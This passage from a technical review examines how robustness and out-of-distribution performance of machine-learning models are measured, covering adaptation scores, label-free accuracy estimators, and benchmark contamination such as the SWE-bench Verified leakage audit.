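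The row for DQN and the displaced view shows how the score is calculated. Its Z_final is 0.644, its Z_end is 0.612, its recovery gain is 0.444 and its average recovery time is 127.6 of the 150 episodes. The numerator is √(0.644 × 0.612) = 0.628 and the denominator is 1 + (127.6/150) × 0.556 × 0.388 = 1.184, so the score is 0.530, as published. Calculating Z_final from the published averages, 0.958 before and 0.440 after, gives 0.626 instead of 0.644. Wibowo and colleagues probably calculated Z_final for each run and then averaged the results, which gives a different value because the formula is not linear.

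### What the smoothed curves conceal

Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate impact of each shift separately from the SAS, and all fifteen values lie between −0.020 and +0.004. These small values do not show that the shifts did little immediate harm, because the success rate is a moving average over the last 50 episodes. One new episode can change it by at most 1/50, or 0.02, so even if a shift made every agent fail at once, the immediate impact would be no lower than −0.02. It would be better to freeze each agent at the moment of the shift and test it on many episodes under the new conditions.

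The moving average also affects Z_post. For the first 49 episodes after the shift, the average still includes pre-shift episodes, which supply about a sixth of Z_post. This helps DQN most, because DQN had the highest success rate before the shift.

Several of the fifteen average recovery times are probably averages of zeros and placeholder values. Five of them are exactly 30, 60 or 90 episodes. With five runs, the average is 90 if three runs never reach the target, and so count as 150, while two need no recovery and count as 0. An average of 90 episodes may therefore not match the recovery time of any run. It would be clearer to report how many runs recovered, how many failed to, and how many never needed to.

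### A larger fall can raise the score

A more basic problem is that Z_final can be higher for a system that got worse after a shift than for one that didn't. Suppose two systems both average 0.5 after a shift, but the first averaged 0.9 before it and the second 0.5. The fraction in the formula is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3 for both. Z_final is therefore 0.5 + 0.4/3 = 0.63 for the first system, which lost 40 points, and 0.50 for the second.

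Wibowo and colleagues intend a higher level before the shift to raise Z_final and a lower one to reduce it. If a system's averages before and after are equal, Z_final equals that average, which they say distinguishes consistently good performance from consistently bad. This is a reason not to score systems only on how much their performance changes. But Z_post alone already distinguishes a steady 0.9 from a steady 0.5, so their explanation doesn't justify giving extra credit to the system whose performance fell further.

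The formula makes more sense as a weighted average of performance before and after the shift. The weight on performance before the shift is (1 − Z_post)/(2 − Z_post), which is close to zero if the system does well after the shift and rises to a half if it fails completely. Someone who cares about both periods might want such an average, though it is odd to give earlier performance more weight when later performance is worse. As a measure of adaptation, it is flawed because it credits the system for performance before there was anything to adapt to. A measure in Balloch's thesis has a similar flaw, because it adds the final reward on the first task to the area under the reward curve on the second.

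The rest of the SAS sometimes corrects the problem and sometimes does not. Suppose three systems all stay at exactly 0.5 after the shift, with a recovery target of 0.9:

| Before the shift | After the shift | Z_final | T_rec / H_post | SAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.633 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.503 | 1 | 0.334 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

The system that lost nothing scores highest because it has nothing to recover and so receives no penalty. The system that lost one point never reaches 0.9, so it receives the full penalty and scores below the one that lost 40 points. A one-point difference before the shift, which could easily be noise, changes the score by a third.

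The Gridworld results show the same effect on Z_final. After the change in starting position, PPO succeeded more often than DQN (0.593 compared with 0.553), but DQN's Z_final was higher (0.694 compared with 0.634) because it had done better before the change. PPO still had the better SAS because its success rate was higher at the end. Anyone using the score should therefore report Z_pre, Z_post and Z_end beside it, and the results of a run without any shift, as Wibowo and colleagues recommend. The run without a shift matters because a system may still be learning the original task when the change happens, as PPO was when the policy implementation changed. Its average success rate rose from 0.734 to 0.807 after that change, but it would have improved more without it.

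### Online accuracy and repeated labels

In the tests described so far, conditions change at a known time. In many real data streams, they change continually, and researchers use *online accuracy* instead. The system predicts the label of each new example, then receives the correct answer and learns from it. Online accuracy is the share of these predictions that are correct. It seems to measure adaptation directly, because a system can only keep scoring well if it adapts as conditions change.

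*Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud et al., 2023) showed that a system can reach a high online accuracy without keeping up with changes in the data. In many streams, neighbouring examples tend to have the same label, for instance because one person uploads several photographs of the same place. Even a "blind" classifier, which never looks at the images, can score well by exploiting this repetition. Existing learning methods could also score highly while retaining little useful information, which suggests that they had learned the same shortcut.

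The effect can be large. Suppose a stream has ten equally common labels and its examples arrive in runs of five, with each run's label chosen at random. A program that always predicts the previous example's label is right on the last four examples in each run, and about a tenth of the time on the first. Its online accuracy is (4 + 0.1)/5 = 82%, although it doesn't use the images at all.

To fix this, Hammoud and colleagues propose *near-future accuracy*, which tests the system on examples slightly further ahead in the stream. In the invented stream, a test five examples ahead always falls in the next run, so the repeating program's accuracy drops to 10%, or chance level. A system that has learned to recognise the images loses much less accuracy. Hammoud and colleagues compared existing methods this way and found that keeping and reusing past data helped systems generalise better to what came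 next.

The tester has to choose how far ahead to look. If the gap is too short, some of the repetition remains, and if it is too long, conditions may have changed again before the test. Both versions also need the correct label for every example, and a hospital may not receive the label for a scan until months later, if at all.

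## Can performance in a new domain be estimated without labelled data?

Almost every measure described so far needs correct labels from the new setting, and these may arrive late or not at all. Without them, a drop in accuracy may go unnoticed. Piratla (2023) warns in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* that machine-learning systems can "fail silently" in this way.

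Several methods therefore try to estimate A(1,2) from the classifier itself, labelled scans from hospital 1 and unlabelled scans from hospital 2.

### Counting confident predictions

Most classifiers attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each prediction. If the classifier were well calibrated at hospital 2, its average confidence there would equal its accuracy. But networks calibrated on one distribution are seldom calibrated on another, as Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, point out. Their alternative, *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), uses the labelled source data to choose a threshold t for the confidence s(x), then applies the same threshold to the target data:

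share of source cases with s(x) < t = error rate on source cases

estimated target accuracy = share of target cases with s(x) ≥ t

Suppose the classifier has the following confidences on ten scans from each hospital:

| Scans | Confidences |
|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.58 |
| Hospital 2 | 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.77, 0.72, 0.66, 0.55 |

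The model is right about nine of the ten scans from hospital 1, so the threshold must be set where one scan falls below it. Any value between 0.58 and 0.74 works, such as 0.70. At hospital 2, eight of the ten scans are above 0.70, so the estimated accuracy is 80%, close to the true 78%.

The estimate can be right even if some of the eight confident predictions are wrong, as long as the number of wrong predictions above the threshold equals the number of correct predictions below it. The threshold ensures that these numbers are equal at hospital 1, but they may differ at hospital 2.

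### Agreement between models

Another approach is to train two models on the same data from different random starting points. If they disagree about 20 of 100 new scans, the estimated error rate is 20%. This estimate is accurate if the models disagree about as often as the first one is wrong. If they make the same mistakes, the estimate is too low, because they agree on the scans they both get wrong.

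Garg and colleagues compared these methods on many datasets. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy, after they had calibrated the models on source data:

| Test data | Average confidence | Two-model disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected pictures | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
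| Satellite images, other years and regions | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews by other customers | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Objects of kinds missing from training | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate method in every row, but its estimate in the last row was still off by 18 points. That test used new kinds of object within familiar classes, as if a model had learned "vehicle" from cars and then had to classify trams. Hospital 2 could face the same problem if it treats children and hospital 1 does not.

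Agreement can be more informative with many models instead of two. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built on the finding that the ID and OOD accuracies of ordinary models often lie close to a straight line. For each pair of networks, they plotted how often the two agreed on OOD cases against how often they agreed on ID cases. When the accuracies lay on a line, the agreements did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. On ImageNetV2, for example, the slopes were 0.95 for accuracy and 0.97 for agreement.

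Measuring agreement requires no labels, so developers can fit the agreement line and use it in place of the accuracy line. Suppose one pair of classifiers agrees on 88% of scans at hospital 1 and 74.3% at hospital 2, and another pair agrees on 92% and 81.9%. For both pairs, the odds of agreement at hospital 2 are about 0.394 times the odds at hospital 1. The accuracy line fitted earlier with labelled scans had the same factor, so the agreement line also predicts 78% accuracy for the original classifier at hospital 2, without using labels from that hospital.

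Baek and colleagues report an average error of at most 2 points on datasets where the agreements lie on a line. If the agreements are scattered instead, a developer can tell without any labels that the estimate is unreliable. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides from several hospitals, R² was only 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement. The match between the two lines is an empirical regularity, and it appeared only for neural networks. Other kinds of model, such as random forests, had accuracies on the usual line but agreements on a different one.

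### Results on 29 datasets

Most early tests of these methods used only a few datasets, many of them artificially corrupted. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. The methods included ATC, Baek and colleagues' agreement method and several scores based on how confident or varied a model's predictions are.

Some of these methods don't produce an accuracy estimate, so Yu and colleagues tested whether each one ranked the models for a dataset in the right order. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, about 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. They called a method effective on a dataset if its correlation was above 0.7.

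| Dataset | Shift | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
| TinyImageNet-C | Artificial corruptions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 2 of 10 |
| NICO++ | New backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 of 10 |
| ImageNetV2 | Newly collected pictures | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 of 10 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 of 10 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays of ill women only | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 of 10 |

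Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods handle synthetic corruptions well but not the variety of natural shifts. Averaging their published correlations supports this. ATC averages 0.86 on the four datasets with artificial corruptions and 0.65 on the other 25, while the agreement method averages 0.91 and 0.63. There are exceptions, as almost every method worked on NICO++, which has natural shifts, and few worked on TinyImageNet-C, which has synthetic corruptions. Yu and colleagues suggest that NICO++ is easy because its new backgrounds change the inputs much more than the relation between inputs and labels.

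(One method, based on an energy score, had a correlation of −0.83 on CIFAR-10-C, which suggests that low values of the score indicate good models. Reversing its sign would raise the average correlation of the ten methods on that dataset from 0.75 to 0.91.)

The worst results came from three datasets in which a spurious feature misleads the models. In CelebA, a collection of portraits, the training images show mostly blond women and dark-haired men, while the test images show only blond men. Yu and colleagues note that models tend to classify these men as not blond with high confidence, so a confidence-based method counts the mistakes as correct answers. Garg and colleagues had proved that ATC gives the right answer in a simple artificial problem with a spurious feature, but their proof assumes that the reliable feature keeps its distribution. On the three real datasets, ATC's correlations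 were 0.05, 0.22 and 0.39.

Even a high rank correlation may be of little use to a hospital with a single classifier, because a method that overestimates every model's accuracy by 15 points still ranks the models perfectly. On Camelyon17, where the correlation was −0.64, a hospital that chose the classifier with the highest estimate would probably get one of the worst.

### Posterior Agreement

A hospital might also want to know how much a change disturbs its classifier, even if it can't check the diagnoses. Carvalho, Torcinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, propose a measure of this called *Posterior Agreement* (PA). They require two properties of any robustness metric:

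- It must not increase as the shift gets stronger.
- It must distinguish models only by their response to the shift, and not by how well they perform the task.

Under the second requirement, a classifier that gives the same answer for every input is as robust as one that is always right, because no shift can change the output of either. Accuracy after the shift does not meet this requirement.

PA compares a model's output for each original input with its output for a shifted version of the same input. With N pairs and K classes, let p′ᵢ(j) be the probability that the model gives to class j for the i-th original input, and p″ᵢ(j) the probability for its shifted version. With no prior information about the models, the formula is

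PA = max over β ≥ 0 of (1/N) Σᵢ log(K Σⱼ p′ᵢ(j) p″ᵢ(j))

The inner sum is large if the model gives high probability to the same class both times, and small if it gives high probability to different ones. The parameter β makes the probabilities sharper or flatter. Sharper probabilities increase the reward for pairs that match and the penalty for pairs that do not, and PA uses whichever β gives the highest total. The score lies between 0 and log K.

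A simple case shows what this measures. If a two-class classifier is equally confident about every scan, and a share m of its predictions (up to a half) change under the shift, the best β gives

PA = log 2 + m log m + (1 − m) log(1 − m)

PA is 0.69 if no predictions change, 0.60 if 2% change, 0.37 if 10% change and 0 if half change. In real models, confidence varies, so PA also depends on how confident the model is about the predictions that change.

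Carvalho and colleagues first tried PA on adversarial attacks. They altered a growing share of CIFAR-10 test images and compared one undefended network with five defended ones. PA and the attack failure rate, an accuracy-based score, mostly gave similar rankings, except for the undefended network. That network was consistently fragile according to PA but looked fairly robust according to the attack failure rate, especially when the attacks were weak or affected few images. It stayed highly confident when an attack changed its answer, whereas the most robust network became much less confident.

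A second experiment used coloured handwritten digits and changed between one and five properties, such as hue, position and texture. PA and the attack failure rate ranked three training methods in the same overall order. When only one property was changed, however, PA ranked ordinary training above invariant risk minimisation, a method designed to ignore differences between domains, even though ordinary training produced more changed predictions. Carvalho and colleagues regard this as a subtle difference that accuracy does not show. It could equally be a reason to doubt PA, since a hospital would probably worry more about changed diagnoses than about changes in confidence.

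The experiments also raise doubts about whether PA meets its two requirements. When the researchers changed all five properties, accuracy fell but PA stayed level or rose slightly, although it is not supposed to rise as the shift gets stronger. When they applied no attack, every network should have had the maximum score, but more confident networks scored higher because the search for the best β stopped too early. This flaw is in the computation, not the formula, but it makes published scores depend on something other than robustness.

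PA was useful for choosing between versions of a model saved during training. When the training data contained misleading associations with a few exceptions, choosing by PA instead of validation accuracy usually improved accuracy on shifted digits, by up to 16.6 points, but sometimes reduced it by up to 2.8 points.

Unlike ATC, PA doesn't estimate accuracy, and it needs matched pairs. A hospital could get these pairs by scanning a few volunteers on both its old and new machines, but two hospitals with different patients can't supply them.

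### Looking inside the model

Piratla points out that methods that use data from the target domain can give no warning until developers have that data. Two papers from 2026 try to predict OOD performance from source data and a model's inner workings.

*Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hazratian and Zia, 2026) examines how a network arranges images internally. The researchers treat each image as a point in a high-dimensional space and link nearby points of the same class into a graph. They calculate the graph's overall complexity ("torsion") and how much the neighbourhoods of linked points overlap ("curvature"). Across versions of a network saved during training on CIFAR-10, accuracy on shifted images tended to be higher when torsion was lower (rank correlation −0.88) and when curvature was higher (0.68).

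Two simpler statistics did better, though. The average length of the network's internal vectors had a correlation of −0.91, and a measure of how unevenly those vectors spread across directions had a correlation of 0.93. In a test of model selection, selecting by torsion gave the best version, with 89.8% accuracy, but this was also the last one saved, which a developer might have chosen anyway. Selecting by a score that combined torsion and curvature gave a version with 86.3% accuracy. Hazratian and Zia intend the combined score only for comparing versions from one training run, and they tested it only on images.

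In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) look for *circuits*, the small sets of neurons and connections that a network uses to recognise each class. They argue that a network that recognises dogs in the same way in photographs and paintings should also recognise them in sketches. Their *Circuit Alignment Score* is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different source domains, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes.

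They tested 48 models on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy in a domain left out of training, compared with 0.73 for accuracy on held-out source data and 0.72 for Baek and colleagues' agreement method. But Yu and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.91 for the agreement method on the same dataset with other models, so the ranking of these methods may depend on which models are tested.

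Banerjee and colleagues describe the score as a prediction from a model's weights, but finding the circuits also requires source data and some extra training. With only one source domain, the correlation fell to 0.39–0.52, which would be a problem for a classifier trained at a single hospital. They prove that the score's ranking of models stabilises as the number of domains grows. They assume that this ranking matches the ranking by OOD accuracy, and support this assumption with experiments on classifiers.

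### The limits of unlabelled data

Ben-David and colleagues published the best-known theoretical result on this problem in 2010. For a two-class task, it limits the error of a classifier h in the target domain T in terms of its error in the source domain S:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

λ = min over h′ of [ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′)]

In words, the target error is at most the sum of the source error, a distance between the two sets of inputs, and the *joint error* λ. Two classifiers may disagree more often in one domain than in the other, and the distance term, half of d, is the largest such difference for any pair of classifiers of the chosen type. Developers can in principle estimate it from unlabelled data, because measuring disagreement doesn't require labels. The joint error is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier of that type can achieve. Calculating it requires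 target labels, because it depends on ε_T(h′), the error of other classifiers in the target domain.

If the source error is 10%, half the distance is 8 points and some classifier gets 95% right at both hospitals, then λ is at most 10 points and the target error is at most 28%. But nobody can know that such a classifier exists without labels from hospital 2. In the earlier example where the definitions of "cat" and "dog" are swapped, the pictures stay the same, so the distance is zero, but a classifier that was perfect before the swap is now always wrong, and λ is 100%.

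The joint error also causes problems in practice. Many methods for adapting a model to unlabelled data make the two domains look alike inside the network, which reduces the distance but not necessarily the error. In *A Study of Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics for Practical and Automatic Domain Adaptation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) describe a case in which target accuracy nearly peaked in the first round of training, before the domains were aligned. They attribute the later decline to target images being pulled into the wrong classes. When they trained models to maximise a label-free score for confident and varied predictions, stronger versions of this training scored higher, but target accuracy fell sharply. They therefore require that a label-free metric remain reliable even when developers optimise for it.

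Garg and colleagues prove a more general limit. Even with complete knowledge of the source domain and the target inputs, determining an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the target domain requires an assumption that fixes the probability of each label given each target input. Covariate shift is one such assumption, provided that the target inputs all resemble inputs seen in the source domain, and label shift is another. The two assumptions can give different accuracy estimates for the same data.

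The flu clinic from the first section illustrates this. In summer, 5% of patients have flu, and 14% of all patients have a fever. A classifier that always answers "no flu" is right 95% of the time. In winter, the clinic sees that 34% of patients have a fever but has no test results yet:

| Assumption | Patients with flu in winter | Accuracy in winter |
|---|---|---|
| Flu causes fever as often as in summer (label shift) | 30% | 70% |
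| A fever means flu as often as in summer (covariate shift) | 11% | 89% |

The unlabelled data are identical in both rows, and so are the classifier's predictions, its confidence and its agreement with other models. Any method that uses only these must give the same estimate for both rows, so it will be wrong for at least one. Testing a random sample of 100 winter patients for flu would require neither assumption and would measure the classifier's accuracy to within about 9 percentage points.

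## What counts as unseen data for a model trained on much of the internet?

The measures described so far assume that the tester knows what data a model was trained on. In A(1,2), the 1 stands for one hospital's scans, and hospital 2's scans clearly come from elsewhere. But if a model was trained on billions of web pages or pictures, its training data may include something similar to almost any test a researcher can think of, and its developer may not disclose that data. A high score on supposedly OOD data could then mean either that the model handles unfamiliar material well or that it was trained on similar material.

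A model can have seen a particular test *item* before, such as an exam question, or it can have seen many items of the same *kind*. Research on image models has mostly studied familiar kinds of picture, while the debate about language models has largely concerned leaked test questions.

### What made CLIP robust

Most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, the re-collected test set, but OpenAI's CLIP models lose only about 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible reasons: the number of training pictures (400 million), the kinds of pictures, the captions, the wording of class names at test time, and the training objective of matching pictures to captions.

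To isolate the effect of the captions, researchers recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures from Flickr. They trained one model on the pictures and their captions, as CLIP does, and an ordinary classifier on the same pictures with class labels. The two models showed roughly the same relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.

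They also tried the reverse, training a network on only the pictures from a set of 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. They then taught it class names by searching the captions for simple word matches. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same pictures with full captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

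The training objective and the wording of class names explained little, and earlier work had already shown that more data of the same kind does not change effective robustness. That left the variety of the pictures as the main cause.

Varied training pictures could help a model either by teaching it features that carry over to new kinds of picture or simply by including the kinds it is later tested on. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this with LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures. Some CLIP models were trained only on natural photographs, without "renditions" such as paintings and sketches. Others were trained on equally large random samples, of which an estimated 8% to 14% were renditions. The models that had seen no renditions were much worse at recognising them, whatever the size of the training set.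 This means that much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise from photographs to art came from the art in its training data.

### Effective robustness with two training sets

Familiar data also distort effective robustness, the difference between a model's out-of-distribution accuracy and the accuracy that a baseline predicts from its in-distribution score. Calculating it requires an in-distribution test set, and two models trained on different data do not share one.

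Suppose classifier P learned from hospital 1 and classifier Q from hospital 2, and both now go to a third hospital. The figures are new and invented:

| Classifier | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | ρ, hospital 1 as ID | ρ, hospital 2 as ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 80% | 75% | 0 | +17.9 |
| Q | 80% | 90% | 75% | +17.9 | 0 |

Among ordinary classifiers trained at hospital 1, the odds of a right answer at hospital 3 are a third of the odds at hospital 1. P has odds of 9 to 1 at hospital 1, so the baseline predicts odds of 3 to 1 at hospital 3, or 75% accuracy. P matches that prediction, so its effective robustness is zero. Q has odds of only 4 to 1 at hospital 1 because it wasn't trained on data from there. The baseline therefore predicts 57.1% for Q at hospital 3, and Q looks very robust because its accuracy is well above that. If the tester uses hospital 2 as the in-distribution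 (ID) test instead, P looks more robust than Q.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, found the same contradiction between models trained on ImageNet and models trained on Flickr photographs. Their solution is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID scores, x and y:

logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

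ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc₁(f), acc₂(f))

In the example, w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 and b = ln 0.5 fit both classifiers. The predicted odds for both P and Q are 0.5 × √(9 × 4) = 3 to 1, an accuracy of 75%, so neither has any effective robustness.

Shi and colleagues applied this to 107 models trained on ImageNet, LAION or mixtures of the two. With ImageNet as the only in-distribution (ID) test, the LAION models had an average effective robustness of 5.96 points over four shifted test sets. With both ImageNet and LAION as ID tests, the average was zero. On ImageNet-R, the set of renditions, using both tests raised the share of variation that the baseline explained (R²) from 0.216 to 0.982.

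The zero is weak evidence by itself because Shi and colleagues fitted the baseline to the same models they then scored. Their check on models outside the fit is more convincing. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.59 to 1.30 points, although 7.49 points remained on ImageNet-R. Models that the researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet with a method meant to preserve robustness kept an average of 4.68 points. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from that result because it is unclear what counts as such a model's training distribution.

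They conclude that CLIP has no robustness advantage over ordinary classifiers. Fang and colleagues also attribute CLIP's better OOD scores to its training data, so the two findings are compatible. But LAION contains renditions, so a test set drawn from it probably does too. Controlling for accuracy on that test set may therefore remove some of the skill that ImageNet-R is meant to measure.

The method also requires the tester to know every model's training data, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out models whose training data is private.

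### Distortions that are rare on the web

Another response is to make test pictures so odd that the web is unlikely to contain anything similar. The blur, noise and fog in the 2019 corruption test, ImageNet-C, were new to models trained on clean ImageNet pictures. But Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found LAION pictures with the same defects, so for *LAION-C* they designed six artificial distortions, including rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, covering it with small image patches ("stickers"), and shifting strips of it sideways like a glitching screen. They applied each distortion at five intensities to ImageNet photographs of 16 broad classes, such as dogs and boats.

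Besides the search, the LAION-C paper gives two kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is. Models do worse on LAION-C, and its distance from LAION in the features of a CLIP network is about 70, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. Neither result is conclusive. A test can be hard without being unfamiliar, as the last few sections showed. The distance (the Fréchet inception distance, or FID) compares the average and spread of two whole collections, so even a collection of blurred photographs taken from LAION itself could be far from LAION as a whole. The best argument for LAION-C is probably that hardly anyone would post pictures like the ones in it.

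Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, two multimodal chatbots and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. Guessing would give about 6% accuracy.

| | All six distortions | Glitched | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best model overall | 67.5% | 70.8% | 53.4% |
| CLIP model pre-trained on LAION | 57.3% | 69.8% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 65.1% | 36.5% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet only | 19.9% | 20.8% | 7.0% |
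| Best person on each distortion | 55.2% | 78.7% | 35.7% |
| Average person | 47.0% | 71.0% | 29.1% |

Models trained on large web collections still did far better than the ResNet-50, so familiarity with blur and noise cannot fully explain their robustness. They also matched or beat people, but Li and colleagues suspect that under the strongest sticker distortion, which hides about 92% of the object, some models classify what remains of the background. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

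To check that the distorted pictures could be classified at all, the researchers fine-tuned the CLIP model on 336,000 training pictures with the same distortions. Its average score on the distorted pictures rose from 57.3% to 87.7%. The fine-tuned model is an oracle, so the earlier split of a loss into difficulty and failure applies. Before fine-tuning, CLIP scored 99.8% on undistorted pictures, 42.5 points higher than on distorted ones. About 12 of those points reflect harder pictures and about 30 reflect CLIP's failure to generalise to the distortions, provided the oracle's gain did not come from traces of the distortions that no other model could be expected to have learned.

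The fine-tuning also shows how quickly LAION-C would lose its value as a test if developers trained models on it. Li and colleagues ask them not to, but cannot enforce this because the dataset is public.

### When a test leaks into training

An input to a language model can be out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to more than one dataset, because developers typically train a model in stages, first on a huge body of text, then on examples of instructions and good responses, and then on people's preferences between answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, propose defining OOD separately for each stage. An input x is OOD for stage k if its probability under that stage's data is below a threshold τ_k. A coding request in an odd format may be in-distribution for the first stage and OOD for the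 second, in which case the model has learned enough to answer the request but misinterprets it.

This helps to explain failures, but testers can rarely apply it. Wang and colleagues note that the first stage's data are often partly or wholly unobservable, so nobody outside the company can calculate the probability. Testers usually settle for the narrower question of whether the model has seen the test items themselves. If it has, the test data are not independent of the model, so the test fails the first condition for a valid holdout test. Researchers call this *contamination*.

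SWE-bench Verified shows how much it can matter whether test data is unseen. The benchmark has 500 real bugs and feature requests from 12 public Python projects. For each one, a model receives the description and the old code, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI curated the benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two problems with it.

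The first is faulty tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in about 82 of the problems (59.4%). Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as the name of a new function, and others checked for features nobody had requested. If a solver working only from the descriptions failed all 82, it could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

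The second issue is leakage. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns to try to draw out details that could only have come from their training. All three models reproduced parts of some problems or their original solutions. Gemini reproduced the text and solution of one problem from little more than its ID number.

The two problems make each other worse. A capable programmer can pass fair tests without remembering the original solution, but a test that requires an unstated function name rewards remembering it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one case, it recalled in its written reasoning which release had introduced the required parameter. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score's 6-point rise over the preceding six months.

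The audit proves contamination but doesn't measure how much that contamination raised any model's score. Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses, and OpenAI doesn't say how many problems leaked.

### Dated, reworded and private questions

Testers have three main ways to find questions that a model has not seen.

One way to get unseen data is to use questions written after the model's training ended. For coding, these could be bugs that programmers fixed after that date. Comparing the model's scores on older and newer questions can reveal whether the older ones leaked into its training data, but only if the tester allows for differences in difficulty. Suppose a model scores 80% on problems from before its cut-off date and 62% on later ones. An older model, whose training ended before either set existed, scores 60% and 52%. The later problems seem to be about 8 points harder, so leakage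 might account for the other 10 points of the newer model's drop.

Questions dated after a model's training cut-off are useful only for a short time, because the next model may train on them. The stated cut-off may also cover only the first stage of training. And if a question depends on recent events, a model can fail it for lack of information, so the failure isn't evidence of poor reasoning.

The second way is to reword old questions or generate new versions of them. A tester can change a published arithmetic problem about 12 apples to one about 17 pears and see whether accuracy falls. This works well if the change alters the answer. Rewording a SWE-bench problem would leave the original solution intact, so a model that remembered it could still use it. New versions also closely resemble the old ones, so a model that has practised on the originals has an advantage. LAION-C does something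 similar with pictures by distorting public ImageNet photographs, which a model may have seen undistorted.

The third way is to keep the questions private, which OpenAI favours despite the cost. In its GDPval test, experts write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST began a programme in July 2026 in which developers submit models for testing on data they cannot see.

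However, keeping test questions secret makes errors in them harder to find. OpenAI's reviewers could identify the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified only because they could read them. A tester who sends private questions to a model on the developer's servers must also trust the developer not to keep them.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which draws on both public and private code, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's probes found less leakage in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete solution word for word. But in a later post, OpenAI reports that pass rates on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that it has since audited this benchmark too. The rise could come from better models, leakage or both. A similar rise on the private tasks would favour better models as the explanation.

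All three methods provide unseen items, but the items may still be of a familiar kind. For example, a new bug in a popular Python project resembles thousands of old ones. A test made of such bugs is a proper holdout test, so it measures ID generalisation.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

Even on unseen questions, a language model's score can mean two things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, from *generalised accuracy*, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those. The same average estimates both, but with different uncertainty.

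Let pᵢ be the probability that a model answers question i correctly. It can lie between 0 and 1 because language models often give different answers to the same question. With n questions and k attempts at each, the variance of the average score is:

for benchmark accuracy: mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (nk)

for generalised accuracy: [variance of pᵢ + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / k] / n

The extra term is there because another set of similar questions might have been easier or harder. Take a benchmark of 100 questions, of which a model always answers 60 correctly, gets 20 right half the time, and always fails the other 20. Its expected score is 70%. The mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.05 and the variance of pᵢ is 0.16, which gives these 95% margins:

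| Attempts per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.4 points | ±9.0 points |
| 10 | ±1.4 points | ±8.0 points |
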